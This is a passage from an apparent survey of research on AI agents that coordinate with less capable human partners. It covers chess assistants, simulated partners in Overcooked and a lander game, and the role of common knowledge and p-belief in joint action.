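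Maia and the 23 models imitate people, but no person played in any of these matches. A person might notice that a partner is making odd moves and try to work out why, which Maia cannot do.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea with people. Their assistant can replace a few of a player's moves, after which the player has to continue alone. They value a move a in position s by what this player will do next:

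Q_H(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V_H(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next position, and V_H is the result the player can expect from a given position. The gain from making move a for the player is Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s). Suppose the novice in the earlier example would win 55 percent of the time without help. Playing the quiet move for her raises this to 70 percent, and playing the sharp move lowers it to 40 percent, even though an expert should prefer the sharp move.

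To estimate V_H, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from human games, with the players' ratings as an input. In a trial with 20 players and 600 games, moves chosen this way significantly improved the results of low- and medium-skilled players. For highly skilled players, they worked about as well as Stockfish's moves. The sample is small, but the pattern is what we would expect, since a strong player is more likely to find the follow-up to a sharp move.

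### When the novice cannot see the reward

The chess programs could usually find a move that was both good and easy to follow. *Toward Capability-Aware Cooperation for Decentralized Planning*, a paper by Jin, Hong and Rinard presented at a 2022 robotics workshop, describes games in which no such action may exist. Two simulated players share a goal and have full information about the game, but the expert searches further ahead than the novice.

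In the first game, two players take turns moving a single figure on a board. A wall of fire separates the figure from a field of coins. Each turn that ends in the fire loses 2 points, and each coin is worth 100. Two experts who look 20 steps ahead cross the fire in 5 turns and collect coins for the other 15, which gives 1,490 points. Two novices who look only 2 steps ahead don't plan far enough to reach the coins, so they stay out of the fire and score 0.

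An expert and a novice together score −20, which is worse than two novices score. The expert steps into the fire, the novice steps back out, and this often repeats until the game ends after 20 turns.

Jin and colleagues then gave the expert an estimate of the novice's planning depth, which it updates after each of the novice's moves. It counts a reward r that lies d steps away as

P(partner's depth ≥ d) · r

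If the novice almost certainly looks only 2 steps ahead, the distant coins count for almost nothing, and the expert stops stepping into the fire. This team scores −2 because the expert steps into the fire once before it learns.

The second game has a narrow tunnel with valuable coins for the expert on one side and low-value coins for the novice on the other. Two experts score 90, and two novices score 4. An ordinary expert and a novice meet in the middle, neither gives way, and they score 0. The expert with the estimate backs out after one turn, and the team scores 4.

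In both games, knowing the novice's limit prevented the harm that the expert's skill had caused, but the team still did no better than two novices. This is partly because the novice could block the good plan and the expert could not explain it. The formula also discounts rewards that the expert could reach without the novice's understanding. The expector seems to use the same knowledge better, because it keeps its own strong judgement of each position and uses Maia only to predict Maia's moves.

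### Steering a partner who can refuse

A partner may also see the better plan and reject it. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, simulate an AI that proposes each action to a person, who either allows it or overrides it. In their main example, a person asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance, the person prefers the restaurant, but close to the shop they take the wheel and stop for a doughnut, which they later regret.

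The simulated person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + γt) of its full value. Suppose γ is 1, the doughnut has a full value of 4, and the restaurant, three steps further on, has a full value of 10. Five steps before the shop, the person values the doughnut at 4/6, or 0.67, and the restaurant at 10/9, or 1.11, so they prefer the restaurant. At the shop door, they value the doughnut at 4 and the restaurant at 2.5, so they now prefer the doughnut.

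The person overrides the AI's action a if

V(s) − Q(s, a) > c

V is the value of the plan the person currently likes best, Q is the value they see in going along with the AI for one step, and c is the effort of taking over. The AI isn't given γ or c and has to learn them from when the person intervenes. In these simulations γ was 7.5, a much stronger bias than in the example above.

When the effort c was very low, the person took over every time and the AI could not help. At c = 0.21, the AI first tried the shortest route and the person overrode it. On later trips, it avoided the shop by taking a route two steps longer, and the person let it. When c was 0.4 or more, the AI could drive straight past the shop.

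In another simulation, a person believed that diagonal moves on a board always failed, although they failed only 10 percent of the time. The AI took about 10 of the 100 steps to work out this belief, and then proposed diagonal moves where the person would allow them. The pair did better than the person alone, and better than the person paired with an AI that ignored the person's beliefs. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the false belief to the AI instead, it learned from the person's overrides and did about as well as the person.

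This kind of help fails when changing the person's mind takes too long. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance. If the person wrongly thinks the sensor is very poor, they won't let the rover pick up a rock based on a distant reading. The AI could repeat the test until the person believes the result, but this may take longer than driving to every rock.

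### Making the AI's goal easy to read

In these simulations the person can see each proposed action before it happens, but often a partner sees only what the AI has already done and has to guess where it is going. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) describe a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is close to both of them, so an AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool will go to the distant extinguisher itself. But if the person watches the AI and adapts, the AI can walk towards the hydrant, and the person will understand that they should fetch the extinguisher.

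Yu and colleagues tested this with close to 1,000 online workers. In their main game, a person and an AI move on an 8 × 8 grid without being able to talk, and each can reach one star and one triangle. They earn points if both reach the same shape without colliding.

In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 games each. A model trained on their moves correctly predicted 79 percent of the moves of people outside its training data, while assuming that people take the shortest path gave the right move 45 percent of the time. In the second experiment, 300 people watched a player make four to eight moves and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. They were right only 55 to 60 percent of the time when the player did not try to make its goal clear. Their accuracy was much higher when Yu and colleagues had trained the player to choose moves that help an observer guess. The best results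 came from assuming that observers expect ordinary human movement rather than shortest paths.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played with one of five AI partners. One partner had learned how people move, but not that people draw conclusions from its own moves. Another had learned both, and its teams did significantly better than those of the other four, including two partners trained with varied groups of simulated players. In one layout, this AI moved up at the start to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people did the same. An AI trained only with copies of itself moved down, which did not reveal its goal, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same goal. In another layout, these two AIs did about equally well, because both waited for the person to move first.

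The assumption that people read the AI's moves can also be wrong. The AI that made this assumption scored 0.77 with simulated partners who paid attention to its moves, compared with 0.66 for the AI that had learned only how people move. With simulated partners who ignored the AI's moves, the scores were 0.58 and 0.63 respectively. The real players' results suggest that most of them were paying attention.

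### Does adapting hold people back or overrule them?

An assistant that plans for a weak partner may keep that partner weak, because a learner who gets only easy positions has little chance to practise difficult ones. Underestimating a partner can hurt performance even when the partner is not learning. The attuned agent, for example, scored 37.5 percent when paired with a stronger hand.

However, skill-compatibility doesn't require a low estimate of the partner's skill, and an assistant can raise its estimate as the partner improves. The chess results suggest starting with a high estimate. An assistant could also treat the partner's future skill as part of the goal and sometimes choose a harder position for practice. None of these studies tested this. The simulated partners had fixed skill, and the trials with people measured their performance only during the task.

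The other worry is that the assistant replaces the person's judgement. Narayanan and colleagues' assistant does this openly when it changes a move. Çelikok and colleagues insist that an AI must never remove an option, and their simulated person can always take over, but this protects the person's judgement less than it seems to. When taking over requires enough effort, the person lets the car drive past the doughnut shop while still wanting to stop. When it requires less effort, the car turns off early to prevent the temptation, and the person may not know why.

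The best defence of the detour is that this person asked for help eating healthily. Without that request, the AI would have to decide for itself whether wanting a doughnut was a mistake or a goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it could not tell from behaviour alone.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which an AI narrows the options and a person chooses among them. The AI rates every action from 0 to 1 and offers those whose rating, after a small random boost, is within ε of the best. At ε = 1 the person can choose any action, and near ε = 0 the AI in effect decides. In an experiment where 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game, those given narrowed options did about 30 percent better than those playing without help and over 2 percent better than the AI alone.

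The second comparison matters because a person with a strong assistant can improve a great deal and still add nothing to what the assistant would do alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) calls this improvement "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for teams that also beat the AI alone. By this standard, Straitouri and colleagues found a small synergy, so there was a practical reason to leave people some choice. But the players could not pick an action the AI had excluded, even if they had a good reason to.

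People also care about which part of a decision they make. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with Maia and chose their role before every move. In interviews, many said that naming the type of piece gave them more control than choosing the move. In Hamade and colleagues' version of the game, the strong program always names the type of piece, so a person playing as its hand might win more games and still feel that the program was controlling their play.

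## Training AI with simulated limited partners

Hamade and colleagues could give their chess programs a realistic weak partner because Lichess has a huge record of human games. No record of similar size exists of people carrying tables together. A robot learning to carry tables with people still needs a partner to practise with, and hiring people for every attempt would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use simulated partners, and the choice of partner affects how well the robot later works with a person.

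### Why practising with a copy fails

In self-play, an agent repeats a task with a copy of itself and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. Programs trained this way, or with other AI agents, have done very well against human experts in games such as Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suggest that this works because those games are competitive. In one of their examples, a program expects 3 points against a flawless opponent but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a matching cooperative example, the program expects 8 points with a flawless partner, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

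Self-play also produces private conventions. Suppose two copies of a robot practise getting a table through the doorway from the first section, where matching earns 1 and a mismatch costs 10. Early on, chance makes one direction slightly more successful, and both copies drift towards it. Once they always tip left, they earn 1 every time and have no reason to watch each other. Another pair, starting from different random numbers, may settle on right. If half of all training runs end in each convention, two robots from separate runs have an average payoff of

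½ · 1 + ½ · (−10) = −4.5

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Pairing agents from separate training runs is called cross-play, and it is the standard cheap test of zero-shot coordination.

Some of these conventions are very strange. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. The agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

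### Learning from recorded human play

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to study the problem. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens, each with different challenges. In one, the players easily collide, and in another, neither player can reach everything needed to serve a soup.

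The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and used each half to make a human model by behaviour cloning, which means training a neural network to predict what a person did in each situation. They trained an agent with the first model and tested it with the second, which stood in for a new person. The agent did much better with this stand-in than agents trained through self-play did.

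A planning program did well with the stand-in when given an exact model of it. When it planned with the other human model instead, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse. The two models came from the same kind of players, so even a small error about the partner can make a planner perform much worse if it relies completely on its model.

In the experiment with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the two agents trained only with AI partners. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of those two agents in the other two.

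The recordings showed where the self-play agents went wrong. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters more situations and might be more robust for that reason alone. They thought this unlikely but proposed testing it by training a single agent through self-play in many different kitchens and seeing whether it then worked well with people.

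### Varied partners without human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a successful partner without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, and save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
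2. Train a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 saved versions, which no longer learn.

Because the 32 agents train separately, they settle on different conventions, and the new agent has to find out which one its partner follows. In the doorway, for example, it would have to watch which way the other robot starts to tip the table. The earlier versions of the agents stand in for less skilled partners.

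These earlier versions turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of test partner, none of which the agent had played with in training.

| Test partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

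Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than agents trained through self-play, in a group with one another, or with a human model. People also preferred it to all three. It used both pots about equally often, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

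The comparison with human data does not show how varied self-play would compare with training on a large collection of human games. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had collected, and used half of them to train the agent's partner. Their human models still performed about as well overall as the earlier ones, so the test was fair to the existing method.

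In *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) compared half-trained agents with unskilled people in Overcooked and found that the two behave very differently. A beginner already knows what a pot is for but may plan slowly, whereas a network at the start of training has learned nothing about the kitchen. Half-trained partners can still be useful, because they teach the agent that its partner may stand still. According to Strouse and colleagues, people in the game rarely move, which an agent trained only with skilled partners never sees.

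### What followed Fictitious Co-Play

Training partners who vary only in skill and conventions do not represent people who want something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where both onion soup and tomato soup earn points and a person prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play still added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including partners with hidden preferences in the training pool, even when those preferences earn fewer points.

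*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that deliberately makes the partners' conventions more varied. When 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the CoMeDi agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner did.

Researchers have also run the test that Carroll and colleagues proposed. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many kitchens can produce an agent that works well with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This gives some support to the explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely.

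Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety. They trained self-play agents across thousands of generated kitchens, saved each agent at three stages of training, and used these saved versions as partners to train a new agent in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does next. In an experiment with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than agents trained with five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for them.

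The prediction task and the variety of kitchens probably explain much of this result. More varied partners cannot explain it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each training pool differed in their choice of actions. In both kitchens where people played, their own pool was the least varied of the four they measured, and CoMeDi's was the most varied.

Their agent also learned to estimate its partner's skill without being told to. Zhang and colleagues could predict the partner's stage of training from the agent's internal state, and their predictions became more accurate as the game went on. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to fill the other, but with a poorly trained one it completed a soup itself. With human partners, the estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported. This is a simple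 form of the skill-compatibility that Hamade and colleagues designed by hand.

### Partners with human delays and blind spots

A researcher can give a fully trained partner the limits that psychologists have measured in people, rather than hope that half-trained agents resemble them. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) does this for a game in which two players land a spacecraft. One player switches the main engine on and off, and the other fires the left or right thruster. Neither can land the craft alone or override the other. They share a reward of 100 points for landing and a penalty of 100 for crashing, with adjustments for fuel, steadiness and distance from the pad.

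The simulated partner controls the side thrusters under these limits:

| Limit | Range across partners |
|---|---|
| Average time to perceive and decide | 80–110 ms |
| Average time to carry out an action | 60–80 ms |
| Average recovery time after an action | 120–150 ms |
| Shortest possible press | 80 ms |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |
| Smallest noticeable change in tilt | about 2.6–4.6°, less when nearly upright |

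If a partner takes 100 ms to decide and 70 ms to act, its thruster fires 170 ms after the craft starts to tilt at the earliest, when eight frames have passed. Like human reaction times, the actual delays vary from one action to the next and are occasionally much longer than average.

A partner with the perceptual limit keeps acting on the last speed it registered until the speed has changed by a set percentage. If the threshold is 10 percent and the last registered speed was 0.5, the partner acts as if the speed were still 0.5 until it has changed by 0.05. Small changes add up, so the partner eventually notices even a slow drift. At very low speeds, a fixed minimum replaces the percentage, because otherwise the partner would notice unrealistically small changes just before landing.

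Simmons and colleagues created 45 partners by drawing each one's limits at random from these ranges. Each partner first learned to fly the whole craft alone, finding the best policy it could for its own delays and eyesight. This is close to Lieder and Griffiths's idea of making good use of limited resources, except that the limits come from earlier laboratory measurements rather than from fitting the behaviour to be explained. The researchers then held the partners' policies fixed and trained another agent to control the main engine alongside them.

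### How human the partners are

As a first check, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues each flew the craft alone ten times. Simmons and colleagues compared their play with that of the 45 limited agents and 45 agents without limits, using 22 measurements such as how long each press lasted. They summarised the differences as an energy distance:

distance(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

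Here X and X′ are two random players from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E is the average. The last two terms subtract the differences within each group, so a group does not seem far away just because its members differ from each other.

Human play was 4.12 away from that of the limited agents and 7.41 away from that of the unlimited ones. When the human group was split randomly in half, the two halves were typically 1.19 apart, and 95 percent of splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits therefore made the agents play more like people, but the agents were still easy to tell apart from them.

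The limited agents matched people most closely in the length of side-thruster presses, which averaged 299 ms for people, 280 ms for limited agents and 47 ms for unlimited agents. Some of this similarity follows from the rule that a limited agent's press lasts at least 80 ms. The limited agents also ended their flights at tilts and speeds closer to people's than the unlimited agents did, which is better evidence of similarity because no rule required it.

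The limited agents matched people's reactions to tilt poorly. People took 286 ms on average to correct a tilt once it passed a set angle, while the limited agents took 131 ms, even less than the unlimited ones. This is shorter than the limited agents' built-in delay, so they must often have started the correction before the craft reached that angle. They may have used the craft's speed of rotation, which Simmons and colleagues delayed but did not blur. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could work out the tilt from that speed.

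The limited agents also varied far less than people in flying skill. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 211 for people, who tended either to land consistently or to crash nearly every time. The agents were all competent pilots with slow reactions, so they didn't represent the people who kept crashing, who probably need a good partner most.

### How well the trained agents coordinate

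Simmons and colleagues compared their main-engine agent with three others. One trained with 45 partners using a version of Fictitious Co-Play, and another came from a population of 46 agents in which each trained with the other 45. The third trained with a single partner while that partner was also learning. They trained ten copies of each agent and tested them with new partners of all four kinds, over 96,000 flights in total.

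The next table gives the average scores. The last column excludes flights with the limited partners and is calculated from the differences that Simmons and colleagues report.

| Trained with | Own kind of partner | Other three kinds | Other kinds except limited partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 | about 268 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | about 258 |
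| One co-learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | about 247 |

The agent trained with limited partners was the only one whose score rose with other kinds of partner. The population and Fictitious Co-Play agents clearly did worse, but the co-learning agent's drop could be due to chance.

Much of this pattern comes from how hard the partners were to work with. All four agents scored lowest with the limited partners. The agent trained with them therefore had a low score with familiar partners and a higher one with unfamiliar partners, while the other three met the limited partners only when tested with unfamiliar ones. Excluding the limited partners shrinks the population agent's drop from 35 points to about 10 and roughly halves the Fictitious Co-Play agent's drop.

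Simmons and colleagues point out this problem and offer a fairer comparison, using only kinds of partner that neither agent had trained with. Their agent scored 4.5 points less than the population agent and 4.0 points more than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but neither difference was statistically significant. It beat only the co-learning agent, by 27.5 points. Even with limited partners, where it should have had an advantage, its 10.5-point lead over the population agent was not significant.

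Training with slow and inattentive partners therefore doesn't seem to make an agent worse with quick ones, but there is no evidence yet that it produces a better teammate than the strongest existing methods. The main claim is about people, and nobody had tested it when the paper appeared. The researchers planned a study in which 100 people would fly alone and with all four kinds of agent. As of early December 2026, no results seem to be public.

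That study would also test cross-play as a measure. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one popular algorithm, pairing agents from different random starts was a reasonable substitute for pairing agents with different implementations. But all the partners were AI agents. In the lander game, cross-play predicts that the agent trained with limited partners will roughly tie with its two strongest rivals. If that agent clearly beats them when paired with people, cross-play will have failed to measure something important.

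### Partners with human biases

Another way to make simulated partners more human is to give them systematic errors of judgement. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for Overcooked with a pool of partners that had known human biases, and report better results than with pools without these biases, in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*. The project page *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* gives three examples: confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs), anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains).

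These biases could produce errors that slow reactions do not. For example, a cook who has decided that the partner is fetching a dish may still believe it after the partner picks up an onion. It is difficult to choose which biases to simulate and how strong to make them. Researchers can use reaction times measured in a laboratory in a game, but the strength of someone's loss aversion over money may be a poor guide to how they deliver soup in the game.

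### Choosing a source of partners

| Source of partners | Cost | Similarity to people | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human play | New recordings for each task | Good in familiar situations, unreliable elsewhere | Better than self-play with 60 people, worse than varied self-play with 114 |
| Varied self-play | Computing time | Low, especially for beginners | Best of the methods compared with 114 people, and with 73 when the kitchens also varied |
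| Built-in limits | Computing time and published measurements | Closer than unlimited agents, but still distinct | None yet for the lander game |

Varied self-play has the best evidence so far, although nearly all of it comes from Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination have used this game. Its kitchens are small and the scoring rule is known, so a method that works there may not work in a real kitchen, where people disagree about what to cook.

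Recorded play is still the most direct source of customs and preferences that the task does not determine. Knowing that people react in 170 ms is not enough to predict which way they usually tip a table. In the lander pilot, for example, people favoured one side thruster over the other much more than the limited agents did, and no one could have predicted that from the agents' delays or eyesight.

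Built-in limits seem most promising for fast physical tasks, where timing matters and recordings are scarce. They could also be combined with the other sources. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like play. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding several human models to a training population, and argue that the models need not each be accurate if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

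### People adapt, but most simulated partners do not

The simulated partners in all three sources usually follow fixed policies, while people learn during the game. In one kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always carried soup right and then down, even when a person was standing in the way. People noticed the pattern and moved aside. The human model could not adapt like this, so an agent trained with it could not learn to make use of a partner who adapts. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the self-play agents did less badly with people than in simulation because people adapted to them.

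Strouse and colleagues kept their partners fixed so that the agent would have to adapt and learn to follow the other player's lead. This is sensible for a first meeting, and Simmons and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the first attempts at working together.

But a robot that has learned to adapt to a fixed partner can fail with one who also adapts. Suppose the robot has learned to tip the table whichever way its partner tipped it at the previous doorway. With a partner who always tips the same way, the robot will match from the second doorway on. Now suppose a person follows the same rule as the robot. If the robot tips left and the person tips right at the first doorway, each copies the other at the second, and they mismatch again. They will keep swapping directions at every doorway until one of them stops copying the other.

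A simulated partner can also change during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaced the partner's policy halfway through and measured how well the agent coped. This tests whether an agent detects a change, but the change did not depend on the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues came closer to human adaptation with an AI that modelled people as drawing conclusions from its moves.

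Human adaptation also makes it harder to compare training methods, because people can learn to work around a bad agent, which narrows the gap between it and a good one. In the planned lander study, each person will fly 20 times with each kind of agent. The first few flights will be the best test of zero-shot coordination. Any improvement after that will come from the person, unless the agent also adapts.

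## Coordinating with groups whose members know and reason differently

Suppose five people have to carry a conference table through the doorway. Each carrier now has to predict what four others will do, and those four are also trying to predict one another. The front carrier may know that the man behind her cannot see the door frame. But he decides when to tip the table partly by what he expects the woman opposite him to do, and she may have missed the last instruction.

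In a group of n people, a member has to make n − 1 predictions about what the others will do. If she also works out what each of them expects from everyone else, herself included, she needs (n − 1)² chains of reasoning. At depth k, the number is

(n − 1)^k

| Group size | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 729 |

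A pair never needs more than one chain. A larger group can also be simple if all its members know the same things and reason in the same way, because the 64 chains are then mostly copies of each other. The group becomes harder to model when its members differ in what they know or how they reason.

The number of possible joint actions grows with group size too. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, simulated an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of the other agent's beliefs. Two agents had to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid, and both shortest routes crossed the middle square. Two agents without this ability collided there and got stuck. An agent that modelled the other predicted the collision and went round. Each agent had nine options per step, which gives 81 combinations for two agents and 59,049 for five. Pitliya and colleagues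 ignore unlikely branches to save computation, but they still expect this growth to be an obstacle in larger groups.

### When joining in is worth the risk

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which a butcher and a baker can make hot dogs together or sell their own products separately. Working alone brings a guaranteed profit. Hot dogs bring more when their price is high, but only if both shopkeepers make their half. The table shows the baker's payoffs in the first version of the game.

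| Baker's choice | Butcher joins in | Butcher works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Join in, high price | 1.1 | 0 |
| Join in, low price | 0.4 | 0 |
| Work alone | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the baker knows that the price is high and believes that the butcher will join in with probability p. Joining in has an expected payoff of 1.1p, so it beats working alone when p is above 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. If joint success pays a, joining in alone pays b and working alone pays c, the threshold is

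p* = (c − b) / (a − b)

This is the same threshold, 10/11, that the two carriers had at the doorway.

The butcher makes the same calculation about the baker. Even if she knows that he knows the price, he still has to be confident that she will join in, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do.

### The electronic mail game

The high price would be common knowledge if each shopkeeper knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on without end. Both could then safely plan to make hot dogs. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his electronic mail game how much can change when two players fall just short of common knowledge.

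In a version with the two shopkeepers, the baker's computer sends the butcher's an email only when the price is high. The butcher's computer confirms automatically, the baker's confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the shopkeepers see only how many messages their own computer has sent. If the price is usually low, they reason as follows:

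1. A butcher who has received nothing thinks that the price is probably low, so he works alone.
2. A baker whose computer has sent one message and received no reply considers two explanations. Her message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the butcher received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent. She can be at most 47 percent sure that he will join in, so she works alone.
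3. A butcher whose computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more makes the same calculation. There is a 53 percent chance that the baker never got his reply, in which case she works alone, so he does too.

The same argument applies after ten messages or a thousand. A more reliable network brings the 53 percent closer to 50 percent but never below 50, so two rational players with a threshold of at least one half will never make hot dogs.

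It is hard to believe that two shopkeepers whose computers had exchanged ten confirmations would behave like this. Rubinstein could only speculate about what people would do, but Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested a game with a similar structure on 802 participants. The players could never reach common knowledge of the important fact, only a finite number of levels of "she knows that he knows". Even with few levels, they usually tried for the higher payoff and wrongly claimed that coordination was guaranteed. The penalties for failing to coordinate left them with less than they could have earned by playing more cautiously.

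People therefore sometimes act together without strict common knowledge, although doing so is risky. Bolander and colleagues leave open whether their players could not tell the difference or assumed that their partners could not. In the second case, the players were modelling their partners' cognitive limits.

### Common p-belief

In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition than common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper on making music together, points out that when p is close to 1, common p-belief supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

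Monderer and Samet also found an equivalent definition without an endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

For example, someone shouts "left" in a noisy hall, and each carrier has an independent 95 percent chance of hearing it. If there are two carriers and both hear it, each is 95 percent sure that the other did. They have common 0.95-belief, which is above the threshold of 91 percent. If there are five carriers and all of them hear it, each is only 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, sure that the other four did, which is too low if all five must tip the table to keep it from falling. Each carrier would need a 97.6 percent chance of hearing the shout for the group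 to reach the threshold.

More levels of knowledge do not necessarily produce a higher common p-belief. After a thousand confirmations, the shopkeepers have a very long chain of "she knows that he knows", but their common p-belief in the high price is still only 0.47, lower than a single shout that both of them probably heard would produce.

### What people did with the same information

Thomas and colleagues told their participants that the price was high, and varied what they knew about the other shopkeeper. For someone playing the baker, the four conditions were:

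- **Private knowledge:** A messenger tells the baker the price but cannot say what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge:** The baker learns that the butcher knows the price. The butcher does not know that the baker knows it.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** The butcher will also learn that the baker knows the price. He will not learn that she has heard about this.
- **Common knowledge:** A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

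In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas put the rate of joining in at about 15 percent with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and about 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* puts it at about 10 percent with private knowledge and just under half with both kinds of shared knowledge.

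The researchers also varied the number of people who had to work together. According to Thomas, the rate with private knowledge stayed at about 15 percent. This remark does not cover the loudspeaker. Even if the rate per person stayed constant, joint success would be much rarer in a larger group. If each person has an independent 85 percent chance of joining in, both members of a pair join in 72 percent of the time, but all members of a group of five join in only 44 percent of the time.

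### A model of how people decide to join in

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) used common p-belief to explain these results. A player who maximises expected payoff would always join in above the threshold and never below it. In the paper's matched p-belief model, people instead join in with a probability equal to the highest common p-belief they think exists. This follows a pattern called probability matching, in which people choose an option about 70 percent of the time if they think it has a 70 percent chance of being the best.

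To calculate common p-belief, Krafft and colleagues had to assume what each shopkeeper considers possible. They set the initial chance of a high price at 25 percent. Where a condition said a shopkeeper was unaware of something, such as a visit by the messenger, they assumed the shopkeeper gave it a 50 percent chance. The table compares the approximate rates with the model's predictions under these assumptions.

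| Condition | People who joined in | Matched p-belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 10–15% | 25% |
| Secondary | about 50% | 50% |
| Tertiary | about 50% | 50% |
| Common | about 85% | 100% |

The model explains why the two middle conditions had such similar rates. With secondary knowledge, the butcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the baker knows the price. With tertiary knowledge, he knows that she knows it, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she heard he would find out. The doubt is one level deeper but equally strong, and common p-belief depends on the weakest belief in the hierarchy.

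This model fitted better than three others, including one based on reasoning levels. The second-best model fitted almost as well but did not predict equal rates in the middle conditions. However, Krafft and colleagues had only four rates to explain, and they chose the 25 percent figure and their interpretation of the private condition partly because these improved the fit. They had no separate data to test the model on, and they call their results suggestive.

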